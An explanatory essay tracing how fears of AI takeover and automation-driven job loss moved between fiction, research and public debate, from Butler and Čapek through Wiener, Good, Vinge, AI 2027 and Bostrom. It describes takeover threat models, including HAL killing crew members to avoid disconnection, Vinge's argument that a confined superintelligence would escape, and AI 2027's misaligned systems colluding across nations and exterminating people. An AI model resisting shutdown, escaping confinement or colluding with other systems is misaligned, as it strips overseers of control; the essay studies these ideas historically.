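# How Fears of Machine Takeover and Job Loss from Automation Spread from Fiction and Research into Public Debate

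## The two fears and the stages by which an idea becomes a public concern

People have feared for more than two hundred years that machines would take their work, and some have feared for more than a hundred and sixty that machines would end up in charge. The older fear is of *technological unemployment*, the loss of work when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. The newer fear is of *machine takeover*, in which machines escape human control and decide humanity's future, in some versions by killing everyone. Both fears predate artificial intelligence (AI). Novelists, playwrights, engineers and economists developed them, newspapers and politicians took them up, and each has faded for decades and then returned. In September 2026 a warning from a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns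 with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

Whether either fear is justified is a separate question from how it spreads, because false ideas can become widely known and sound ones can remain obscure.

### Two claims with separate origins

In the best-known definition, from the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), technological unemployment occurs when people find ways to do without labour faster than they find new uses for it. If machines in a region eliminate 1,000 jobs a month while employers create 800, the number of people out of work grows by 200 a month, and it keeps growing until the two rates meet. The definition doesn't require the machines to be clever or the gap to be permanent. The essay is more optimistic than the term suggests. Keynes called the gap "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted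 that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century.

Researchers who discuss machine takeover more often write of "loss of control", a related but broader term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is less demanding, requiring only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition requires a catastrophe. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that computer viruses have long multiplied almost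 irreversibly without bringing down the internet. In a takeover, the machines outside human control must also end up deciding what happens to everyone else.

The 2026 safety report lists three conditions for the severe scenarios: systems that can undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. None of these conditions involves employment. Machines could do half the world's jobs and remain fully under human control, and they could in principle seize a country that had full employment.

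The two fears also started with different people. The economist Robert Shiller traces the fear of job loss in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now* (2019). Economists took up the question after the riots of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery, and in 1821 David Ricardo abandoned his earlier view and conceded that machines could make the population "redundant". An early source for the fear of takeover is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler sent to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1863. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people were breeding their own successors. Unlike Keynes, who wrote about unemployment without takeover, Butler described a takeover in which nobody loses a job. People work harder than ever, because the machines need feeding, repairing and reproducing,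 and their owners gradually sink to the position of well-kept horses and dogs.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920, combined the two fears. In it, a factory sells artificial workers so cheaply that every other manufacturer must buy them or go out of business. When one character says that all the workers in the world will be unemployed, the general manager agrees and promises that goods will soon cost almost nothing. Within ten years, workmen in America have revolted and smashed robots, people have armed the robots to put down the revolt, and governments have used them as soldiers. The robots then kill everyone except one builder. Job loss is therefore one of the steps that lead to extinction in the play, but Shiller mistakenly writes that the play doesn't consider that robots might put people out of work. If an economist writing the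 history of this fear remembered only the uprising, many theatregoers probably did too.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also connects the two fears, arguing that people could lose their influence without an uprising or any scheming by machines. Its premise is that states and firms look after people partly because they need them. That need shrinks as machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions, art and companionship. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to attend to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The argument depends on how much that need matters. Anyone who thinks that votes, courts and habit can protect people without economic leverage will see this as a path to unemployment but not to takeover.

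Most public debate mixes the two claims without any such argument. *The Overton Window widens*, a 2023 forum post, collects examples of AI risk in mainstream media; its title refers to the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. One example is an AI company's warning that rapid progress would disrupt employment and the balance of power, which would in turn make it harder to build AI carefully. That passage states a connection between the two fears. Often people state none, and then offer reassurance about one fear as if it covered the other, even though machines could become disobedient while unemployment is low, and people could lose their jobs to machines that can be reliably switched off.

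| Date | Event | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 | Luddite riots in England | Unemployment |
| 1821 | Ricardo's chapter on machinery | Unemployment |
| 1863 | Butler's letter to The Press | Takeover |
| 1920 | Čapek's *R.U.R.* | Both |
| 1930 | Keynes's essay | Unemployment |
| 1951 | Alan Turing's lecture on machines taking control | Takeover |
| 1965 | George Terborgh's book *The Automation Hysteria* | Unemployment |
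| 1984 | *The Terminator* | Takeover |
| 2023 | AI researchers' statement on extinction | Takeover |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | Takeover |

### Five stages between the page and the law

Someone may publish an idea, many people may come to know it, many may believe it, many may rank it as important among their other worries, and a government may act on it. These are five different stages, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

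Print is the easiest stage to reach. Butler's letter reached it the day the newspaper published it, and Butler returned to its idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as John Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. An idea can stay at this stage for a very long time. *Dormancy* is a period in which an idea survives in books or small groups but gets little public attention.

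The *Terminator* films are the standard example of an idea becoming widely known. In the first, from 1984, a military computer network turns on humanity and sends a killing machine back through time. The series made machine takeover familiar to people who had never opened a book on computing, but it does not seem to have made many of them expect it. A reader commenting on *The Overton Window widens* guessed that most people had filed such films under "just science fiction". That is one person's guess, but the post itself indirectly supports it. It addressed people who were nervous about saying aloud that AI might overpower humanity, and argued that they would not look as strange as they feared. Thirty-nine years after the film, people who took its premise seriously still expected embarrassment. The film's fame may even have made this worse, since a listener could dismiss the worry by naming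 the film.

The same post reports that 55% of Americans said AI could eventually pose an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. This is evidence of a mild belief, since it is easy to agree that something "could eventually" happen. It doesn't show how people rank the threat against other concerns, because someone can agree and still worry far more about rent, wages or a parent's illness. The post also reports that 55% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI much as the United States regulates medicines, but this doesn't show priority either, since people approve of many measures that they would never write to a legislator about.

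A politician's promise to introduce a bill is only a statement, though it can be mistaken for government action. Senator Bernie Sanders made such a promise after the September 2026 warning, when he said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban *superintelligence*, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An example of government action is California's Senate Bill 53, a law described in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). It counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report.

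Ideas can skip these stages or go through them out of order. The California law echoed an earlier expert report on AI policy, so the concept could have passed from specialists to legislators while most Californians had no opinion on it. The fear of job loss at first moved in the other direction. Workers were breaking machines in 1811, ten years before Ricardo published an explanation of how their fear might be justified. Ideas can also return to earlier stages, as when a concern the public once ranked highly becomes something people have merely heard of.

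### Words for how ideas move

A *narrative* is a story, true or invented, that people retell because it explains events or carries a lesson. Shiller stresses the lesson, describing a narrative as a story that attaches meaning to a sequence of events. For example, whenever someone in a family talks of resigning, the others might bring up the cousin who left a steady job, opened a café and lost the house.

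An *agenda* is the short list of issues that the news, the public or a government is attending to at a given time. The list is short because attention is limited. A one-hour parents' meeting, for example, may cover the broken boiler, the school trip and the car park but leave the leaking roof until next month, however bad the leak is. *Agenda-setting* is the process by which one group's attention influences what another group considers important. The influencing group is usually the news media.

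*Salience* is how important people consider an issue compared with others. It can change while beliefs stay the same. A household may know that its smoke alarm has a flat battery but replace it only after a house down the street burns. The fire makes the battery a higher priority without changing what anyone believes about the alarm.

*Framing* means presenting an issue so that some causes, harms and remedies stand out more than others. Shiller gives the example of Social Security, the US public pension scheme. Most American employees' payslips describe the deduction for it as an insurance contribution, so workers see themselves as buying something they will later be entitled to, although the scheme also moves money from richer to poorer people.

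Finally, a *messenger* is a person or organisation whose public statement brings a claim to a wider audience. For example, people can overlook a road closure notice in the town hall for three weeks until the head teacher mentions it at the school gate, without adding any information. The commenter who blamed the "science fiction" label made a similar point about AI, suspecting that journalists who had ignored the films listened to technology billionaires and leading scientists.

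### What counts as evidence of spread

Different stages have to be detected in different ways. For the long periods before opinion polls, historians rely on counts of words in books and newspapers. Shiller used Google Ngrams, which charts how often a phrase appears in scanned books each year, to show that "technological unemployment" rose rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s and that "automation" became prominent in the 1960s. Such counts reach back centuries and take little effort, but they measure only what authors write, not what readers know or think. In 1930, when the phrase "technological unemployment" was already becoming more common in books, Keynes still assumed that some of his readers had never heard it. Word counts also don't show an author's attitude. Terborgh's *The Automation Hysteria*, which attacked the alarm of its day, adds to the count for "automation" just as an alarmed book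 would.

Citations can trace an idea from one work to another, which word counts cannot do. The 2026 safety report, for instance, credits early concern about loss of control to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founders of computing and related fields. But authors often look for distinguished predecessors to cite after they have made up their minds, so a citation shows that a writer knew of an earlier work but not whether the idea came from it.

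Polls are the only one of these tools that measures public opinion directly, and a well-drawn sample can represent a whole country. They can measure familiarity, belief and rank, provided that the pollster asks about each. But the wording of a question can make the results misleading. Many people may answer yes to "Could AI eventually threaten humanity?" while very few of the same people, on the same day, name AI when asked "What is the most important problem facing the country?", and a headline writer can use either result.

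None of these methods shows that one thing caused another, but experiments can. Researchers randomly assign people to read an article or watch a clip, give a comparison group something else, and ask both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the article or clip. But the setting is artificial. Participants pay attention because they were asked to, and they usually answer within minutes, whereas a film affects its audience over years and alongside many other influences.

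Legislative records (bills, hearing transcripts, statutes, official codes) have exact dates and wording, and they are the best evidence that a government has acted, but poor evidence of why it did. For example, California's law lists loss of control as an incident to report, but its text cannot show how far the legislators who voted for it were responding to worried constituents, to the experts' report or to each other.

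## How fiction and research borrowed the idea of machine takeover from each other

Novelists took the idea of machine takeover from science, and scientists later drew on their fiction. Some of these borrowings are easy to prove because the borrower named the source, consulted the scientist or acknowledged the influence in a letter. For others, the only evidence is a similarity between two plots. The idea also changed as it was borrowed. In most fiction, the machine turns on people because it resents them or wants to be free, while the researchers described machines that do harm while pursuing the goal people gave them, or that leave people behind by designing better machines.

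### Butler's joke and Čapek's factory

Samuel Butler got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he reached New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler's first published response was an anonymous 1862 dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of the theory. He published his letter about machines in June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius.

Butler borrowed the mechanism of Darwin's theory as well as its name. Organisms that suit their surroundings leave more offspring, and Butler argued in The Press that machines evolve in a similar way, as people select the ones most useful to them. He wrote that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. The small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe was left over from a broad base that had once kept the heat off the table, like an organ an animal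 no longer uses. Nobody in the letter resists the machines, because each improvement is worth having when it arrives. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

In the letter, Butler imagined machines free of jealousy, greed and ambition, and expected them to be kind to the people who tended them.

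Some critics thought that the chapters on machines in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* mocked Darwin, and Butler wrote to Darwin to apologise. In that letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called his theory of machine takeover "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun". He said his real target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century work of theology, and that he wanted to show how a little ingenuity could make an absurd proposition plausible. He admired Darwin and feared he had offended him, so he may have played down how seriously he had once taken the idea.

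The robots in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* rebel, and one named Radius declares that he wants no master and wants to be master over people. But the play deals first with labour costs. In a passage that Shiller quotes, the general manager says that the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the smallest requirements. In the exchange about unemployment that Shiller overlooked, from the same act, the manager says that there will be no work left, rather than new jobs, and that people will be free to do only what they enjoy. The play therefore raises the question of what people would live for without work before the question of whether they would survive.

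### Turing and Wiener take Butler seriously

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). He said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Butler's *Erewhon*.

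That citation shows that Turing drew on fiction for the idea of machine takeover. He argued that machines would become more capable than people because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He gave no reason why more capable machines would end up in charge, and at that point he referred his listeners to a novel. In the same talk, he said he expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

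Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) named Butler four times and wrote of "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler". He complained that people dismissed the danger because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers haven't put in. His counterexample was a draughts program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games. After ten to twenty hours of working and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

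Wiener explained the danger through folk tales and a horror story. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy enchants a broom to carry water, cannot stop it and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a factory official tells him that machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. In both stories the magic does exactly what was asked, without malice. Wiener also listed the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to destroy the fisherman, but that tale fits badly because the genie is malicious.

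Without the stories, Wiener's argument has four steps:

1. A machine that learns can find strategies that its designers did not foresee.
2. It can act faster than people can work out what it is doing, so they may not know when to switch it off.
3. It pursues the goal that people gave it, which may differ from what they want.
4. Therefore people may fail to prevent a disaster that they had the power to prevent, because they find out too late.

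His practical advice was to check, before starting such a machine, that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that don't sell. This example is weak, because most owners would notice the unsold bottles. A much stronger example is his machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games doesn't match what a country wants, the machine could win on points and sacrifice the country.

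A reader can reject any one of these steps, whereas a story like the apprentice's leaves little room for dispute. One reader might deny the second step by proposing to slow the machine down or to require human approval for each action. Another might deny the third and expect designers to correct the goal as they discover mistakes.

The bottle-maker's bankruptcy also falls short of takeover, because the factory still does not rule him. Wiener moved from accident to domination by comparing machines to slaves. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This comparison returns to the older idea of a servant with a will of his own, so even Wiener's paper did not complete the change from rebellion to misdirected goals.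 Wiener compared machines with magic again in *God & Golem, Inc.*, a 1964 book for general readers that won a National Book Award after his death, according to The Marginalian (2019).

### Good's argument and Kubrick's film

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in a 1959 report for IBM that a good enough machine could design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer need to work. The result might be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving people.

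In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers might build a machine that could design its own successor. They would first build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then, for slightly more money, of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected low-grade robots designed by the main machines to cause unemployment along the way, and he hoped the machines would suggest remedies. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In the next chapter of the same book, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed well, arguing that being unemployed is harder than most jobs.

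The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. "Ultraintelligent machine" was his term for a superintelligence, and his argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion".
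4. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The weak point is the word "explosion". If the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next improvement is 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines improve for ever but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion can happen only if the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. In 1962 Good had considered a possible ceiling on machine intelligence and judged it "odds on" that there was none, but this was a guess. An editor of that volume added a bracketed note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long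 time.

Good was on balance hopeful about the machine, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. He describes how a machine might grow too capable for people to correct, but not what it would try to do. Wiener describes how a machine might try to do the wrong thing, but in his example the owner can still close the factory. A person who accepts both arguments can believe in a takeover without believing that any machine resents its makers.

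Good found it curious that people rarely discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction, and remarked that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He summarised one plot, in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. But he named no story or novelist, and the works he cited for the explosion were all his own.

Good's use of that plot is a small example of how a story becomes an argument. In the story, one machine refuses, and the joke is that it worries like an employee. Good treated the refusal as an objection to his third step, since a machine able to design its successor might decline to do so. He answered that the machine could keep its job and improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. His version drops the character and the joke and makes a claim about any machine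 of this kind, which a critic can test for errors. Good had raised the same objection and given much the same answer in 1962 without mentioning a story, so he may have thought of the problem himself and later used the plot as an illustration.

Ideas also moved from Good's field to the cinema. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* describes a memo that Kubrick sent a colleague on 22 September 1965, during early production of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He wanted someone to advise on "dialogue and jargon" for the computer scenes and suggested that IBM lend him a person. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* notes that Kubrick consulted Good. Kubrick also took advice from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at MIT, who talks about the work in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on "2001: A Space Odyssey"*.

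The consultations show that researchers had contact with the filmmakers, but they are weak evidence that the researchers shaped the plot. Kubrick consulted the man who had just published the argument about an intelligence explosion, yet nothing in the film resembles one. HAL, the ship's computer, kills members of the crew after learning that two of them may disconnect it, but it never designs a better computer.

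### Vinge, novelist and professor

Good's paper got little attention for decades. One of the people who revived it was Vernor Vinge, a science fiction novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. During his career, he brought the idea of a "singularity", a point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable, from fiction into research. In an interview with Strange Horizons, Vinge said that his story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, already mentioned some of the consequences, and that he first used the word in this sense on a panel at an AI research conference in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print.

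*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which Vinge wrote for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, made the term well known. He published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), in a magazine the same year. In it he quotes Good's definition and the explosion argument but leaves out some sentences in the middle, including Good's remarks about science fiction. He then credits his fellow writers, saying that those who tried to work out the future in detail were perhaps the first to feel the effect, because they met "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty in inventing a plausible plot doesn't show that superintelligence is near, since it may instead reflect the limits of their imagination.

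Vinge thought that Good had not followed the argument to its most disturbing consequences, and described several himself, including the possible physical extinction of humanity. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs beforehand, until predictions of "true technological unemployment" finally came true. He argued that even terrified governments could not prevent any of this, because each advance gives such an advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

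He opposed the proposal to confine such a machine with a very short story. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with limited contact with the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. The example is persuasive partly because readers put themselves in the machine's place and bring their own wish to escape. A machine without that wish might spend the 114 years on its assigned task. The argument therefore depends on the machine wanting something that confinement prevents, which the story implies without stating. Most stories of robot rebellion have the same hero, a prisoner who longs for freedom.

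### Proven debts and chance resemblances

The strength of the evidence varies from link to link, and even good evidence leaves something open.

| Borrowing | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin to Butler | The 1863 letter's title and the 1872 letter to Darwin | How far Butler was joking |
| *Erewhon* to Turing | Turing named the novel | Whether he had reached the idea without it |
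| Butler and tales of magic to Wiener | Wiener named them | Whether they gave him the argument or only illustrated it |
| Science fiction to Good | A general remark and one plot | Which stories he read, and when |
| Good and Minsky to *2001* | Kubrick's consultations and Minsky's account | What either man changed in the script |
| Good to Vinge | Direct quotation | Whether Vinge knew Good's work in 1966 |

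A resemblance between a story and a researcher's idea is weak evidence that one was borrowed from the other. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots built to serve people and guard them from harm. They follow this instruction so thoroughly that they forbid people to do anything risky. Muehlhauser includes the story in his timeline, and it appeared thirteen years before Wiener's paper described the same danger. But Wiener, who readily named other tales, did not name this one, and both men could have got the idea from the legend of King Midas. In 1962, Good suggested that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit and decide to join together. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), American and Soviet defence computers link up and take control of the world. Jones may have read Good, but two people worrying about computers during the Cold War could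 easily have invented the same plot.

Historians can also count the borrowings that researchers acknowledge. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Only 83 papers, or 1.4 per cent, contained the term "science fiction" or a variant. In 31 of these the mention was trivial, such as a film genre in a recommendation system, and just 21 named a particular work or author in a relevant way. One of the 21 was a 2009 study of disagreements between people and machines. It took its title from HAL's polite refusal to obey an astronaut, in a film that researchers had advised on four decades earlier.

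The search would miss a paper that discusses HAL without using the words "science fiction", and most of the papers it covered had nothing to do with takeover. Still, the low count suggests that fiction influences research mostly through reading and conversation that go uncited. Some computing specialists read it for more than entertainment. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, Ascher (1962) surveyed stories about computers for readers of a computing magazine and argued that such fiction was more valuable for its treatment of social and moral questions than for its predictions.

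### Arguments that analysts write as stories

In recent years analysts have turned the arguments back into narratives. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows, almost month by month, an invented company called OpenBrain that uses AI systems to speed up its own research. Each system helps to build the next, as in Good's argument, and one of them has goals different from those its makers intended, as in Wiener's. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control. In the other, it races on, and in 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of their plans, not out of resentment. In that ending the American and Chinese systems strike a deal, much as Good's American and Russian machines do.

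AI 2027 openly mixes story and forecast. It presents its technical forecasts separately and credits one of its five authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, with rewriting the main text in an engaging style. Critics can therefore dispute an estimate without having to argue with the plot, but most readers see the plot first. I. J. Good could leave the date, the company and the weapon open, whereas a scenario writer must name them, and each added detail makes the exact sequence less likely. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 33 per cent. The story may still feel more believable than the bare argument, because the reader can picture it. People also often make the reverse mistake of thinking that the argument has failed when a date in the scenario passes without incident, although the argument never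 depended on that date.

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published an imaginary report from June 2028 about job loss from AI, which it called a scenario and not a prediction. In the report, AI systems stay under human control and work as their buyers hoped. Companies replace office workers with them, and the former employees cut their spending. Companies that lose sales then buy more AI to save money, which puts more people out of work. Keynes expected the gap between jobs lost and jobs created to close in time, but this loop would keep widening it. The loop depends on the money companies save not being spent elsewhere. If the owners of the machines spend their profits, if prices fall enough for everyone else to buy more, or if a government pays the unemployed, as Selfridge proposed in 1962, demand recovers and the loop weakens or stops.

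## Why the takeover argument stayed with a few specialists for decades

Norbert Wiener's warning about misdirected goals and I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion were both in print by 1965. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two in his 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*. In between, most AI researchers ignored the argument, while novelists, their readers and a few small organisations kept it going. It briefly reached the general press in 2000.

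### Sleeping beauties

A *sleeping beauty* is a scientific paper that other researchers barely cite for years and then cite heavily. Early studies found such papers by setting cut-offs for how long the neglect had to last and how many citations had to follow, so the results depended on the cut-offs. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with a score, the *beauty coefficient*. To calculate it:

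1. Count the paper's citations in each year, from publication to the year in which they peak.
2. Draw a straight line from the first year's count to the peak.
3. For each year, subtract the actual citations from the height of the line.
4. Divide this shortfall by the year's citations, or by 1 if there were none.
5. Add up the results.

In symbols, B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), where cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Here is an invented paper that peaks at ten citations in its fifth year:

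| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Shortfall after division | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 14. A paper whose citations rose evenly from zero to ten would score 0. The shortfall is 4 in both year 2 and year 3, but it counts half as much in year 3 because two researchers had noticed the paper by then. The "awakening" is the year when the paper is furthest below the line, which here is year 4, just before the jump.

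Real scores can be far higher. A 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption, whose citations surged in 2002, scores 11,600. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen scores 2,258, so even a famous author's work can be neglected. Ke and colleagues scored 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and the rest.

Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80 per cent received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For example, a 1977 social science study of conflict in a small group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for their methods.

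Long neglect is no sign that a paper was ahead of its time, because most neglected papers never become widely cited. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which uses cut-offs, puts the chance that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years will become a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand.

### The citation record of Good's paper

Good's 1965 paper looks like a sleeping beauty, but calculating its sleeping-beauty score would require a complete count of its citations for every year. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, has a partial list of works that cite it. Of 50 works on the list, only one dates from before 2000, a 1975 paper by Good himself about weighing hypotheses. Four date from 2000 to 2009, three of them by Bostrom. Another three date from 2010 and nine from 2012. Good returned to the subject in a 1970 paper, but apparently no article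 cited it for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

The list omits Vernor Vinge, who quoted Good in 1993, and includes a paper on rodent evolution with no apparent connection to intelligent machines. It also gives little evidence of what engineers were reading.

Still, the cluster in 2012 probably stems from a long analysis of Good's argument that the philosopher David Chalmers published in the Journal of Consciousness Studies in 2010, since four of the nine works appeared in that journal. This fits the pattern that Ke and colleagues found, in which a second discipline discovers a paper that the first has neglected. But a philosophy archive would show the same pattern even if computer scientists had been citing Good all along.

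Citations of Good's paper after 2012 are harder to interpret because they could simply reflect more people writing about AI. Citations of AI papers in general began to grow faster after 2013, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 leading AI conferences.

### Disappointing machines

An *AI winter* is a slump in funding and interest, usually after researchers have promised more than they could deliver. In 1966 a committee advising the US government gave a very sceptical account of machine translation, and the government cut its funding dramatically. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a bleak survey of AI for Britain's research council, and the government stopped supporting the subject at most universities. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes how researchers gave up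 on building a whole mind and turned to separate problems such as vision and speech. Machines still struggled to pick up a ball, so few people feared a takeover, and questions about what would happen if researchers succeeded came to seem distant, even silly.

The AI winters explain why researchers neglected Good's argument in the 1970s better than they explain why it was still neglected in the 1980s, when money and optimism returned. Japan began a huge computing programme, and the US Department of Defense spent $1 billion on one of its own between 1983 and 1993. *The Terminator* and Vinge's first article on the singularity brought the idea an audience in the same decade, but AI researchers still left Good's argument alone.

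### Embarrassment or disbelief

Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics had avoided the subject because they didn't want to be mistaken for cranks. This explanation suits him, since it implies that his critics lacked nerve rather than that they had better arguments, but other evidence supports it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts that in 2003 the astrophysicist Martin Rees placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. By January 2015 Rees had co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and was writing in a London newspaper that nobody knew where the boundary with science fiction lay.

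Researchers may avoid an idea because it embarrasses them or because they think it is nonsense, and it is hard to tell which. A meeting in 2009 helps to separate the two reasons. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist and president of the main professional association for AI researchers, invited colleagues to Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz had known Good, who called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and had noticed that people outside the field were now studying Good's 1965 paper like a Bible.

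The participants at Asilomar were free to take the subject seriously, but most were still sceptical. They asked whether intelligence has an upper limit, and whether a program could rewrite itself without breaking down. One of the organisers summed up the mood as "it's all academic". David McAllester, who chaired the panel on long-term questions, disagreed. He said he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 per cent certain of safety for fifty years. Some panellists also worried about raising a false alarm, so concern for reputation still mattered, but disbelief seems to have mattered more.

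### A question without a home

Good's argument touched on engineering, economics and ethics but didn't belong to any one field, so a young academic who wanted to work on machine takeover had no obvious department to join. Few journal editors would have known whom to ask to review the work. The AI researchers' association also gave almost no attention to the social effects of AI until Horvitz became its president in 2007.

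Nanotechnology, the building of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a comparable case. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) found that scholars who study technology and society took almost no interest in it during the 1990s, although novelists published at least 37 books about it between 1985 and 2000. The scholars began studying it in about 2001, when the US government started funding research on its social effects.

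The lack of a research field better explains why researchers kept neglecting the takeover argument than why they first neglected it. If many of them had thought it urgent in 1965, they could have started a journal.

### Bill Joy and the remedy nobody wanted

In April 2000, the magazine Wired published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end the human species because their products might copy themselves and get out of control.

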